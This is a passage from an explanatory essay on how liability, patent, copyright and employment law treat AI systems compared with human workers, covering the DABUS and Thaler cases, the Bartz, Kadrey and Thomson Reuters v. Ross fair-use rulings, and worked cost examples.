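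Brady makes nearly the opposite objection in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*. Respondeat superior is the Latin name for vicarious liability. A human employee can go against the company's plans, but Brady thinks an AI system carries out the design the company gave it, so it is part of the company and not a rogue worker. The customer with a $50 loss would usually get the same result under either theory, because the company pays under both.

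Another difficulty is that vicarious liability only passes on a wrong that somebody has committed, so a court would still have to decide when a program's answer was careless. Under Abbott's test, it could ask whether a reasonable person would have given that answer. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that any such scheme should meet, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of becoming law, and finds that most available schemes fail them.

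### What the gap is worth to an employer

The clerk in the earlier example earns $40,000 a year for answering 10,000 questions, and gives 200 wrong answers that cost customers $50 each. Fifty of those wrong answers are careless, and together they cost customers $2,500. Two hypothetical programs make the same mistakes, one at $4.10 a question and the other at 40 cents. The table leaves out payroll tax.

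| Yearly cost to the shop | Clerk | $4.10 program | 40-cent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or price alone | $40,000 | $41,000 | $4,000 |
| Shop pays for the clerk's careless mistakes only | $42,500 | $41,000 | $4,000 |
| Shop pays for careless mistakes by either | $42,500 | $43,500 | $6,500 |

If the shop answers for the clerk's mistakes but not the program's, it saves $1,500 by buying the $4.10 program, even though that program costs more than the clerk's wage and is no more accurate. Customers lose the $2,500 that the shop would have repaid. Under Diamantis's rule, the shop would keep the clerk rather than buy the $4.10 program, but it would still buy the 40-cent program, which saves it $36,000 a year.

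If the employer bears the $3,060 payroll tax, the clerk costs $45,560, and the weaker program, at $4.10 a question, is then cheaper under either rule. The shop would buy any program costing up to $4.56 a question with the liability gap and up to $4.31 without it, so closing the gap removes a little under half of the bias. A law that made the shop pay for all 200 of the program's mistakes would overcorrect, because the shop would keep the clerk unless a program cost less than about $3.56 a question, or $3.25 without the payroll tax.

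For a refund desk, the real gap is probably smaller than in the example, because few customers sue over $50. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision. The gap could be much larger in lending or insurance, where one careless mistake may cost a customer thousands of dollars.

### Who pays, the vendor or the business

A business that pays a customer for a program's mistake may try to recover the money from the vendor, but its contract often makes this difficult. Loring, a lawyer at the firm Jones Walker, describes a "liability squeeze", in which courts make vendors answer for discrimination while vendors write contracts that shift the cost to the businesses that buy their software. Those businesses then pay for failures in systems they cannot fully check.

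Suppose a faulty update leads the 40-cent program to promise 2,000 customers a $50 refund that the shop does not owe but has to honour, at a total cost of $100,000. A clerk would have made the mistake one customer at a time, and somebody would probably have noticed sooner. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the vendor pays $4,000 and the shop pays the other $96,000.

If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent a year, it adds an average of $1,000 a year to the cost of using the program, whether the shop or the vendor pays. A vendor that accepted more of the risk would charge more, so the limit should hardly affect the choice between clerk and program if the shop estimates the risk correctly. A shop that overlooks the risk will automate too readily.

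The limit does affect how safe the program is. Suppose a safeguard would cost the vendor $200 a year for each shop and halve the risk, saving $500. Only $20 of that goes to the vendor, so it has no reason to add the safeguard unless shops know enough to ask for it and pay for it.

A contract between a software vendor and a business normally does not bind the people the software harms. A job applicant who never agreed to Workday's contract with an employer can sue Workday for the full loss, though the contract may then require the employer to repay Workday.

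*Governing AI Agents* (2025) looks to agency law for a way to spread liability among the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. It considers holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard than general-purpose ones, much as the law expects more of a specialist. But large developers might then avoid specialised work and leave it to companies with fewer resources, whose agents would be less reliable.

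## Stephen Thaler's claims for an AI inventor and an AI author

When a program causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. Patent and copyright offices likewise look for a person to credit when a program produces something valuable, and if they find none, nobody owns the result. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has challenged this rule since 2018. He says his AI system DABUS made two inventions without him, and that another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, made a picture.

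Thaler wanted to name the software as the inventor or author and hold the rights himself, much as a company owns what its employees create. Abbott launched the Artificial Inventor Project, which has tested the patent claims in many countries, so the cases are also an attempt to get courts to adopt legal neutrality.

### DABUS in the patent courts

A patent gives its owner the sole right to make and sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Thaler filed two patent applications in Britain in late 2018 and others abroad. One invention was a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal shape, with bumps and hollows that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. The other was a device for attracting attention.

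In the United States, the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. The judges thought this wording settled the matter and dismissed Thaler's policy arguments as speculative. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, according to World IP Review.

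The UK Supreme Court also kept to the text of the law in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). All five justices agreed that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a person, but said they were not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable. Thaler also argued that he owned the inventions because he owned DABUS, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The justices answered that this doctrine applies to physical property, and that the Act's complete list of who may receive a patent does not include the owner of a machine.

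In Japan, Thaler argued that Parliament wrote the patent statute before anyone had thought of AI inventions, and that judges should interpret it according to its purpose, which is to develop industry. The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) held that the statute grants rights only for inventions made by people. The judges thought the legislature should decide how to treat AI inventions as a matter of industrial policy, and that it might want to protect them on different terms from human inventions.

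An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. South Africa is the only country to have granted a patent that names an AI as the inventor. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that South Africa's patent office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements. The grant is therefore poor evidence of what a South African court would decide.

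Thaler partly succeeded in Germany, where he offered the patent office several versions of the form naming the inventor. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice rejected the versions that named DABUS or nobody, and one that named Thaler but added to the patent description that an AI had created the invention. It accepted a version that named Thaler as the inventor "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". The judges held that a person qualifies as the inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the result, even if the AI did most of the work. They did not decide whether building, owning or prompting the system is enough, because the patent office does not check who the inventor really was.

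The German judges also thought the rule would not leave useful inventions without protection, because no known system searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence. If that is right, every AI invention has a human inventor, and Thaler's problem was that he refused to name himself as the inventor.

### The Creativity Machine's picture

Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as its owner. The Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in March 2025.

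The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett (2025), writing for the court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, inferred the meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer of copyright needs a signature. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Millett conceded that no single provision settles the matter, since married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law forbade them to own copyrights. But Millett concluded that together the provisions make sense only if authors are human. The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

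Thaler's best argument for equal treatment was that a company counts as the author of what its employees write, so he should count as the author of what his machine made. Millett replied that this rule passes on to the employer a copyright that a human's work has already created. The picture had no human author, so there was no copyright to pass on.

This opinion discussed policy more than the patent rulings did. Thaler warned that the rule would discourage creative work. Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still copyright what they make with the help of AI. If the rule did hold creation back, Congress would have to change it. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but he raised this argument too late for the court to consider.

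On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The government's lawyers had recommended that it refuse (IPWatchdog, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*), although groups on both sides of the debate wanted the justices to clarify the law. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

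### What a person who uses AI can own

Few people want to disclaim any part in the work, as Thaler did. Most want to use AI and own the result, so the important question for them is how much they have to contribute.

The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the same test to all inventions, whether or not AI was used. The office compares AI to laboratory equipment and asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete, working invention in mind. A general goal or research plan is not enough. The guidance replaced a 2024 version that used a test designed for human co-inventors to judge a person's contribution to an invention made with AI.

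The wording is neutral, but the test is much easier to pass for someone who worked without AI. If an engineer asks for a stronger container and the AI returns a finished design, the engineer can describe the invention in full, but the idea came from the software. The guidance allows AI to "generate ideas" as long as the human conceived the invention, but it does not explain whether understanding the AI's finished idea counts as conception.

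Courts may judge inventorship differently, because the guidance does not bind them. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 商傳媒, summarises advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, which expects defendants in patent suits to argue that no human made the invention. A patent contains numbered claims that each define something it covers, and the firm warns that one claim without a human inventor could void the whole patent. It advises inventors to keep their prompts. Giving an AI the genetic data of patients with a particular cancer and asking for genes that meet set conditions is good evidence of a human idea. Asking it to find possible treatments in all cancer data is not good evidence, unless the person then does creative selection or testing. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should pay less for such patents because of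 this doubt.

The Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. People hold copyright in what they write or draw themselves, and in their creative editing or arrangement of the AI's material. The Office recommended no change in the law.

Britain, by contrast, has since 1988 protected works that a computer generates with no human author, and it treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author. For generative AI this is usually whoever typed the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. The same prompt can therefore produce a picture that is protected in Britain but not in the United States. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes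 to end protection for works with no human author but keep it for works that people make with AI's help.

| | A person uses AI | AI works alone |
|---|---|---|
| US patent | Yes, if the person conceived the invention | No |
| German patent | Yes, if the person significantly influenced the result | No, but the court doubts that this happens |
| US copyright | Yes, for the person's own contribution | No |
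| UK copyright | Yes | Yes, but the government proposes to end this |

### How much the rules hold AI back

The Artificial Inventor Project's *Book Release—The Reasonable Robot* describes AI as held back by "an antiquated legal framework". An example with invented numbers illustrates how much. Suppose a packaging company pays an engineer $150,000 a year to invent one new container a year. The design is worth $400,000 to the company with a patent, but $100,000 without one because rivals copy it. An AI system could do the inventing for $15,000, but to count as the inventor, the engineer would have to spend a quarter of the year defining the problem and developing the AI's suggestions.

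| How the company invents | Value of the design | Cost | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | $400,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| AI alone, no patent | $100,000 | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| AI and a quarter of the engineer's time | $400,000 | $52,500 | $347,500 |
| AI alone, if the law allowed a patent | $400,000 | $15,000 | $385,000 |

Refusing the patent seems to put the AI at a disadvantage of $300,000 a year, but the company can reduce that to $37,500, the cost of a quarter of the engineer's time, by keeping the engineer involved. The rule saves only that quarter of the job. Courts would have to require more than nine-tenths of the engineer's year to stop the company from using the AI at all.

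The company could also name the engineer as inventor without giving the engineer any real part in the work. The US patent office presumes that the named inventors are the right ones, and the German office does not check. If there were a 10 percent chance that a court would later cancel the patent, the company would gain $355,000 on average, slightly more than by following the rules. Cheating would be less profitable than following the rules only if the risk rose above 12.5 percent. Thaler raised this problem in Japan, adding that when an AI is the true inventor, there is no cheated person to challenge the patent. The judges accepted that these could be problems with the present law, but left them to the legislature.

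Copyright law also tempts applicants to hide what an AI did. Millett mentions a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose AI-made images the Copyright Office refused to register in 2023 although the application named a human author. Some people dispute such refusals. An applicant who passed the images off as hand-drawn would probably have had no trouble registering them. Abbott wants AI named as the author partly to stop people from taking credit for work they have not done.

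Patents matter more for drugs than for containers, because drugs need expensive clinical trials. Suppose an AI finds a promising drug by itself, and testing it on patients would cost $500 million. If rivals could sell copies as soon as it was approved, no company would pay for the tests. Regulators keep copies off the market for a few years even without a patent, but that may not be long enough to recover the money. Secrecy can protect a manufacturing process, but rivals can analyse a drug once it is on sale. Refusing patents on AI inventions could therefore do the most damage to drug development. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, worries more generally that AI could weaken the economics of drug discovery.

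### Protection as a reward for people

Abbott and the defenders of human-only rules disagree about what protection is for. In The Breaker's interview *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, Abbott argues that patents exist to benefit society, not inventors, by encouraging people to innovate, commercialise and publish. A person who sets up an AI to solve a problem responds to that encouragement as much as one who hires an engineer. This is a good answer to Millett's remark that machines do not respond to incentives, because the machines' owners do. Employers likewise own their employees' inventions so that they have a reason to fund them.

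The British government, by contrast, thinks copyright should encourage and reward human creativity, and most people who answered its question about this agreed that works made solely by AI should have no protection. German law gives inventors a personal right to recognition as well as any right to profit. Society can want people to keep inventing and painting for their own sake, just as Gates wants to reserve some jobs for people. Abbott calls this argument "simply not right", especially for patents. The argument is weaker for patents, since a patient cares more about having a drug than about who found it.

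Incentives also matter less when a work takes almost no effort to make. Copyright exists because a novel takes years to write and minutes to copy, and a picture that an AI makes in ten seconds needs no such help. If lack of protection held AI back, Britain's 1988 rule protecting computer-generated works should have given it an advantage, but the government had no evidence that the rule is still of value. The US and China invest far more in AI without any specific rule of this kind, as *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* notes, although some Chinese courts have found copyright in AI output. The comparison is rough, because many other things attract investment.

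Refusing protection also affects what creators can earn. Suppose a publisher can pay an illustrator $500 for a drawing or get one from an AI for $1. It will use the AI's drawing for a blog post, where it doesn't care who copies the image. But it will hire the illustrator to draw a character it hopes to sell as a toy, because the right to stop copying could be worth thousands of dollars. If US law protected the AI's drawing, the illustrator would lose that job too. Refusing protection does undercut illustrators a little further by letting anyone reuse AI drawings for free, but a competitor who reuses one saves only a dollar.

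The human-author rule therefore protects illustrators in the most valuable part of their market. How long this protection lasts depends on how much human editing the Copyright Office requires. If an hour of retouching is enough, the publisher will pay for only that hour. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the ruling in principle but expects it to have little practical effect, for much the same reason.

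Abbott also considers the fear that one company's AI would outdo everyone and patent everything. In the interview, Abbott says that society would still get a cure for cancer, and that patents expire. This answer is weak if the patents cover things that others would soon have found anyway. An earlier article by Abbott gives a better answer.

### When everything becomes obvious

Patent offices reject inventions that would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary average worker in the field who knows the existing technology. The idea goes back to 1851, when the US Supreme Court cancelled a patent for making doorknobs of clay or porcelain instead of metal or wood, because any skilful mechanic could have done it.

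In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), Abbott argues that this imaginary worker should change as real workers do. US courts already consider factors such as workers' education and the speed of innovation in the field, and Abbott would add the technologies workers use. Once inventing with AI is the normal way to do research in a field, he would replace the imaginary worker with an inventive machine. An examiner would determine how widely the field uses such machines, choose one that represents the average worker, and decide whether the invention would be obvious to it. To make this possible, applicants would have to disclose when a machine did an inventor's work.

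People find it hard to guess what would be obvious to a machine, so Abbott suggests testing whether standard machines can reproduce the invention easily enough. An examiner could give the problem to a common AI system ten times and refuse the patent if most runs produced the same container. The system would have to be trained before the application became public, or it might repeat the answer from its training data.

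This is the patent version of Abbott's second step for drivers, in which courts judge people against the machine. It holds human and AI inventors to the same standard, which rises whenever machines improve. A person would need an insight that ordinary AI could not easily match, and Abbott thinks new patents would most likely come from specialised data that the public cannot see. In the extreme case, everything would be obvious to common computers, and patents in their present form would end. Abbott does not think this would be a disaster, because patents restrict competition and society does not need to reward inventions that the average worker can produce routinely.

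In the packaging example, the higher bar would affect jobs more than letting AI be an inventor would. Suppose the standard AI could reproduce the container, so no one could patent it. The engineer working alone would then lose the company $50,000 a year. The engineer and AI together would earn it $47,500, and the AI alone $85,000. Today's rule saves a quarter of the engineer's job because the company needs a human to get the patent. If there were no patent to get, the company would have no reason to keep the engineer, whether or not the law allowed AI inventors.

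Engineers who can do what the machines cannot would become more valuable, since only their inventions would earn a patent. The change might also come more slowly than the article implies. A post on the patent law blog Written Description (2018) also argues that the standard should adjust as computers make inventing cheaper, but expresses doubt that changing the imaginary worker is the right way to do it, because few cases now depend on how skilled that worker is.

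## Whether machines may learn from books as people do

AI systems can write stories and draw pictures because their makers trained them on people's work, mostly without asking or paying. Whether that training is lawful is a separate question from who owns what the systems produce. Abbott's principle suggests a simple argument that it should be lawful. A novelist may read a thousand novels, learn from them and write one that takes readers from them all. The novelist owes the earlier authors nothing beyond the price of the books. If a model does the same, the same rule should cover it.

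Copyright law treats machines and people differently because it gives authors control over copying but not over reading, and a computer has to copy a book to train on it. An AI company in the United States therefore needs a defence called fair use, which a reader does not need.

### The fair use test

Fair use excuses some copying that would otherwise be illegal. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The main question about purpose is whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. Quoting a novel in a review is easy to justify as fair use, but giving away the whole novel on a website almost always breaks the law.

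No formula combines the four factors, and the copier has to prove the defence. A company that fails to prove it can usually still use the books if it pays for permission, so the dispute over AI training is mostly about money.

### Two judges in the same court

In June 2025, two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on AI training within two days of each other and disagreed about whether it is comparable to human learning.

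In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The authors compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write, hoping to show that training was an ordinary use of a book and that they could forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because nobody can charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also complained that models would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup answered that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

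Alsup also held Anthropic to the same rule on piracy as a person. Someone who copies a textbook from a pirate site breaks the law whatever they learn from it, and Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent library. Its scanning of printed books was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy the company had bought.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which covers only its past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. Most of them would have cost a few dollars used, and under Alsup's ruling a company can train on a book by buying one copy.

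Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Judge Vince Chhabria called Alsup's comparison inapt. He reasoned that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. Even if none of these works copies a protected book, together they could take so many sales that people stop writing. He called this harm market dilution and expected it to decide many future cases in authors' favour.

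Meta won anyway, because the authors offered almost no evidence of dilution. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. To prove dilution, authors would have to show that the model can write books that compete with theirs, that readers buy those books instead, and that the model does this better because it trained on copyrighted work.

| | Alsup, in *Bartz* | Chhabria, in *Kadrey* |
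|---|---|---|
| Is training like teaching people to write? | Yes | No |
| Does a flood of competing works count as harm? | No | Yes, if authors can prove it |
| Do lost fees for training licences count? | No | No |
| Was downloading pirated books fair use? | No, not to build a permanent library | Yes, because the purpose was training |
| Who won on training? | Anthropic | Meta |

The judges agreed that the licence fees authors would have charged for training do not count as harm. Chhabria explained that any copier could have paid a fee, so if lost fees counted, every case would go against the copier.

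### Where a model differs from a reader

The US Copyright Office had already rejected the comparison with human learning in a May 2025 report on AI training. It argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training starts from perfect copies and produces a model that works at superhuman speed and scale. It added that a student could not lawfully copy every book in a library to learn from them. The Office still concluded that some training uses may be fair and others not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes.

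The argument about copying is weaker than it looks. A company that buys a book, scans it and throws the paper away ends up with one copy, like any reader who buys it. Training makes further copies, so many that Anthropic said it could not estimate the number, but nobody reads them.

Memory is a better reason to treat the two differently. During training, a model repeatedly guesses a missing word and adjusts itself according to whether it was right, and some passages end up stored almost word for word. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books and still found the training fair, because software filters kept the text from reaching users. He treated the model much as the law treats a person who knows a novel by heart, who breaks no law until they write it down or perform it in public. In Meta's case, experts who tried to make the model reproduce the plaintiffs'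 books never got more than about 50 words and punctuation marks at a time.

Speed and scale matter most for jobs. Suppose 100 romance writers each publish two books a year, and readers buy 600,000 copies in all, or 3,000 of each title. Ten newcomers learn from these books and start to compete. The table assumes readers do not buy more books in total.

| The ten newcomers | New titles a year | Copies sold of each existing writer's title |
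|---|---|---|
| Write two books each | 20 | 2,727 |
| Use a model to publish 100 each, a tenth as appealing | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Use a model to publish 100 each, just as appealing | 1,000 | 500 |

With the same freedom to learn, existing writers lose 9 percent of their sales in the first case and 83 percent in the last. The two judges differ mainly on whether copyright law should take this loss into account. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, argues that copyright exists to promote progress, not to shield existing authors from competition. Readers in the example do get more choice. Chhabria answers that copyright promotes progress by giving people a financial incentive to create, so copying that destroys the incentive defeats the purpose.

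Scale also helps the AI companies on one part of the fair use test, the purpose of the copying. Chhabria thought Meta's use was more transformative because a tool anyone can use might multiply creative work in a way that teaching individual students does not. The same scale could have counted against Meta on market harm if the plaintiffs had brought evidence of it.

Human learners also buy books, so authors may lose income if AI models replace those learners. Suppose a crime novel earns its author $2 a copy, and 1,000 of its buyers hope to write crime novels themselves. The author earns $2,000 from them. An AI company buys one copy, which earns the author $2, or nothing if it is second-hand, and the company's model can then write for everyone. If the learners give up because the model does the work, the author loses up to $2,000 and gains at most $2. The gap is smaller in practice, since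 some learners borrow from libraries.

People who learn from books and succeed pay income and payroll taxes on their earnings, but the model does not. Lost taxes are not a factor in fair use, and charging for a copyright licence would be a roundabout way to recover them.

### Later rulings in the United States

In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for court decisions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages that answered it well or badly. They took thousands of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its Westlaw service.

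In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with Westlaw, so the use was not fair. The ruling seems consistent with treating AI systems and people equally. A publisher that hired people to copy 2,243 headnotes into a printed rival would probably have lost too.

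The ruling's implications for chatbots are less clear. Before the decision, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's system generated no text, that the headnotes were not very creative, and that Ross competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. Mills nevertheless reads the decision as denying fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. On that reading, it contradicts both California judges, who refused to count lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks generative AI companies should worry (Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), says the court did fair use a disservice.

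The next big decision will probably come from New York, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works. If the judge counted each work separately and found no fair use, the legal minimum of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the economist Joshua Gans and the US government are among those who have filed arguments for fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training was probably fair, but that a chatbot probably goes too far when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. The judge had not ruled by early November.

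### Europe

The European Union has no general fair use defence. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. An author in the EU can therefore forbid machines, but not people, to learn from a book on sale to the public. The rule is openly unequal, although companies pay nothing for this copying when the owner has not objected.

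In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of the works they learned from. The Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Because OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs, the judges held that the models contained copies, which the copyright exception for computer analysis does not cover. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

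The Munich court treated a machine's memory as a copy, which no court would do with a singer's memory. There is some reason for the difference, since a singer cannot hand out their memory to millions of users.

### What has happened to writers and illustrators

Most of the evidence on creators' incomes comes from online marketplaces, where researchers can count jobs. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared job advertisements on a large freelancing platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within eight months, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to those for more manual work. Advertisements for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, but more freelancers competed for each one.

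Earnings seem to have fallen less than advertisements. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations won about 2 percent fewer contracts and earned about 5 percent less a month. Experience and high ratings did not protect them. Both studies' data end in 2023, long before the current models, so today's losses are probably larger.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online image market that began to accept AI-made pictures. The number of pictures for sale jumped and buyers bought more, while artists who did not use AI left. This resembles the flood that Chhabria described, but buyers also benefited, which the term "harm" leaves out. The book market may be moving the same way. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel (2026) estimate that the number of new books released has roughly tripled since 2022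 and that their average quality has fallen.

Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 British novelists in 2025, and 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income. Novelists worried about AI may have been more likely to answer, and few writers can tell why their sales fell.

None of these studies separates the effect of training on copyrighted work from the effect of AI in general, as an author would have to do in Chhabria's court. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) come closest. They asked several AI models and writers from leading creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages. In blind comparisons, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts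 preferred the AI versions. The extra training and the writing cost about $81 per author, 99.7 percent less than a professional would charge.

The experiment shows that training on copyrighted books can make a model a much better substitute for writers. But training on everything one author wrote is more targeted than ordinary training on millions of books, so a general chatbot may gain less from any one author's work.

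### What a licence would change

Training AI on books for free lowers the price of replacing creators only slightly. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, and expected $2 billion to $3 billion of revenue from generative AI in 2025. If it passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by 3 to 5 percent. The publisher in the earlier example, who can pay an illustrator $500 for a drawing or get one from an AI for $1, would then pay at most $1.05 for the AI drawing. Licensing at this price would protect only jobs where AI saves the publisher less than five cents.

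The need for permission could matter more than the price. If enough owners refused, models would write and draw worse, and publishers would have to pay people to fix more of the output. But an author who refuses alone achieves little. Suppose a company needs 500,000 books and can choose from a million. Each author will face the same competition from the model whether or not it was trained on their book, so even $50 is better than nothing. Authors could hold out for more only by bargaining together, and Chhabria found that no organisation licensed these rights collectively. Shared among 500,000 books, Meta's $100 million would come to $200 each.

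Paid licensing would mainly move money from AI companies to creators, and it could make the AI industry less competitive. A fixed fee of $100 million is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 50 percent for one that earns $200 million. A royalty set as a share of revenue would take the same percentage from both. New companies would still be at a disadvantage to those that trained for free before the rules changed, unless the older companies also had to pay.

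Owners may also refuse licences to keep rivals out. Ross asked to license Westlaw's material before it turned to contractors, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Meanwhile, Thomson Reuters used its headnotes to train its own AI search tool. If every owner of a large archive could refuse its rivals, the companies best placed to build AI would be those that already own the material or can afford exclusive deals, and publishers that buy AI would have fewer suppliers.

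Meta argued that having to pay would stop the technology. Chhabria called this "nonsense" and expected companies to buy licences or use books out of copyright, though they might move somewhat more slowly or earn somewhat less. If a country requires payment, companies may also train their models elsewhere, as the Getty case suggests, and then sell the results to its publishers.

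## Employment law, which burdens only human work

Employment law applies only to people, while patent and copyright law apply to what both people and machines produce, even if the results differ. A shop that replaces its clerk with a program avoids payroll tax and many other duties.

### What an employer owes a person

In the United States, employers must pay at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, or more in many states, and time and a half to most hourly workers after 40 hours a week. Nearly every state makes employers insure their workers against injury on the job. Employers with 50 or more staff must allow up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for a new child or a serious illness, and offer full-time workers health insurance or risk a penalty. Employers with 100 or more must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

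American workers have little protection from unfair dismissal. Outside Montana, an employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids, and no federal law forbids replacing a clerk with a program because the program is cheaper.

Private employers spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 went to wages and $14.07 to benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). For full-time workers, legally required benefits cost $3.76 an hour, about 10 percent of wages. Insurance Business' *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits* lists these as Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and insurance against injury at work. The payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare is 7.65 percent of wages and paid leave, or about $3.16 an hour for the average full-time worker.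 This leaves some 60 cents an hour for the two kinds of insurance, just over 1 percent of the $54.00 an hour that such a worker costs.

Other benefits cost far more, but employers provide many of them by choice. The table shows average hourly costs for March 2026, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer costs per hour worked for employee benefits* (2026).

| Benefit | Cost per hour worked | Does federal law require it? |
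|---|---|---|
| Paid leave | $3.54 | No, though some states require paid sick leave |
| Health insurance | $3.41 | Larger employers must offer it or risk a penalty |
| Overtime and premium pay | $0.44 | Yes, for most hourly workers' overtime |

Together these cost $7.39, nearly three times the employer's payroll tax on the average wage. Low-paid workers get much less. At the 10th percentile of wages, insurance costs the employer 72 cents an hour, compared with $3.51 at the median, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table omits the minimum wage because it is part of wages. It raises an employer's costs only where the market wage would be lower.

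A benefit is less of a burden than a tax of the same size because the worker gets something for it, as Larry Summers argued in 1989. Suppose the shop spends $4,000 a year on health insurance for its $40,000 clerk, and the clerk values it at 65 cents on the dollar, the share that Acemoglu and colleagues used. If the shop dropped the insurance, it would have to raise the clerk's pay by $2,600 to keep the job as attractive. Only the remaining $1,400, or 14 cents a question, works like a tax, compared with $3,060 in payroll tax on the same clerk.

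### Estlund's case for moving the cost

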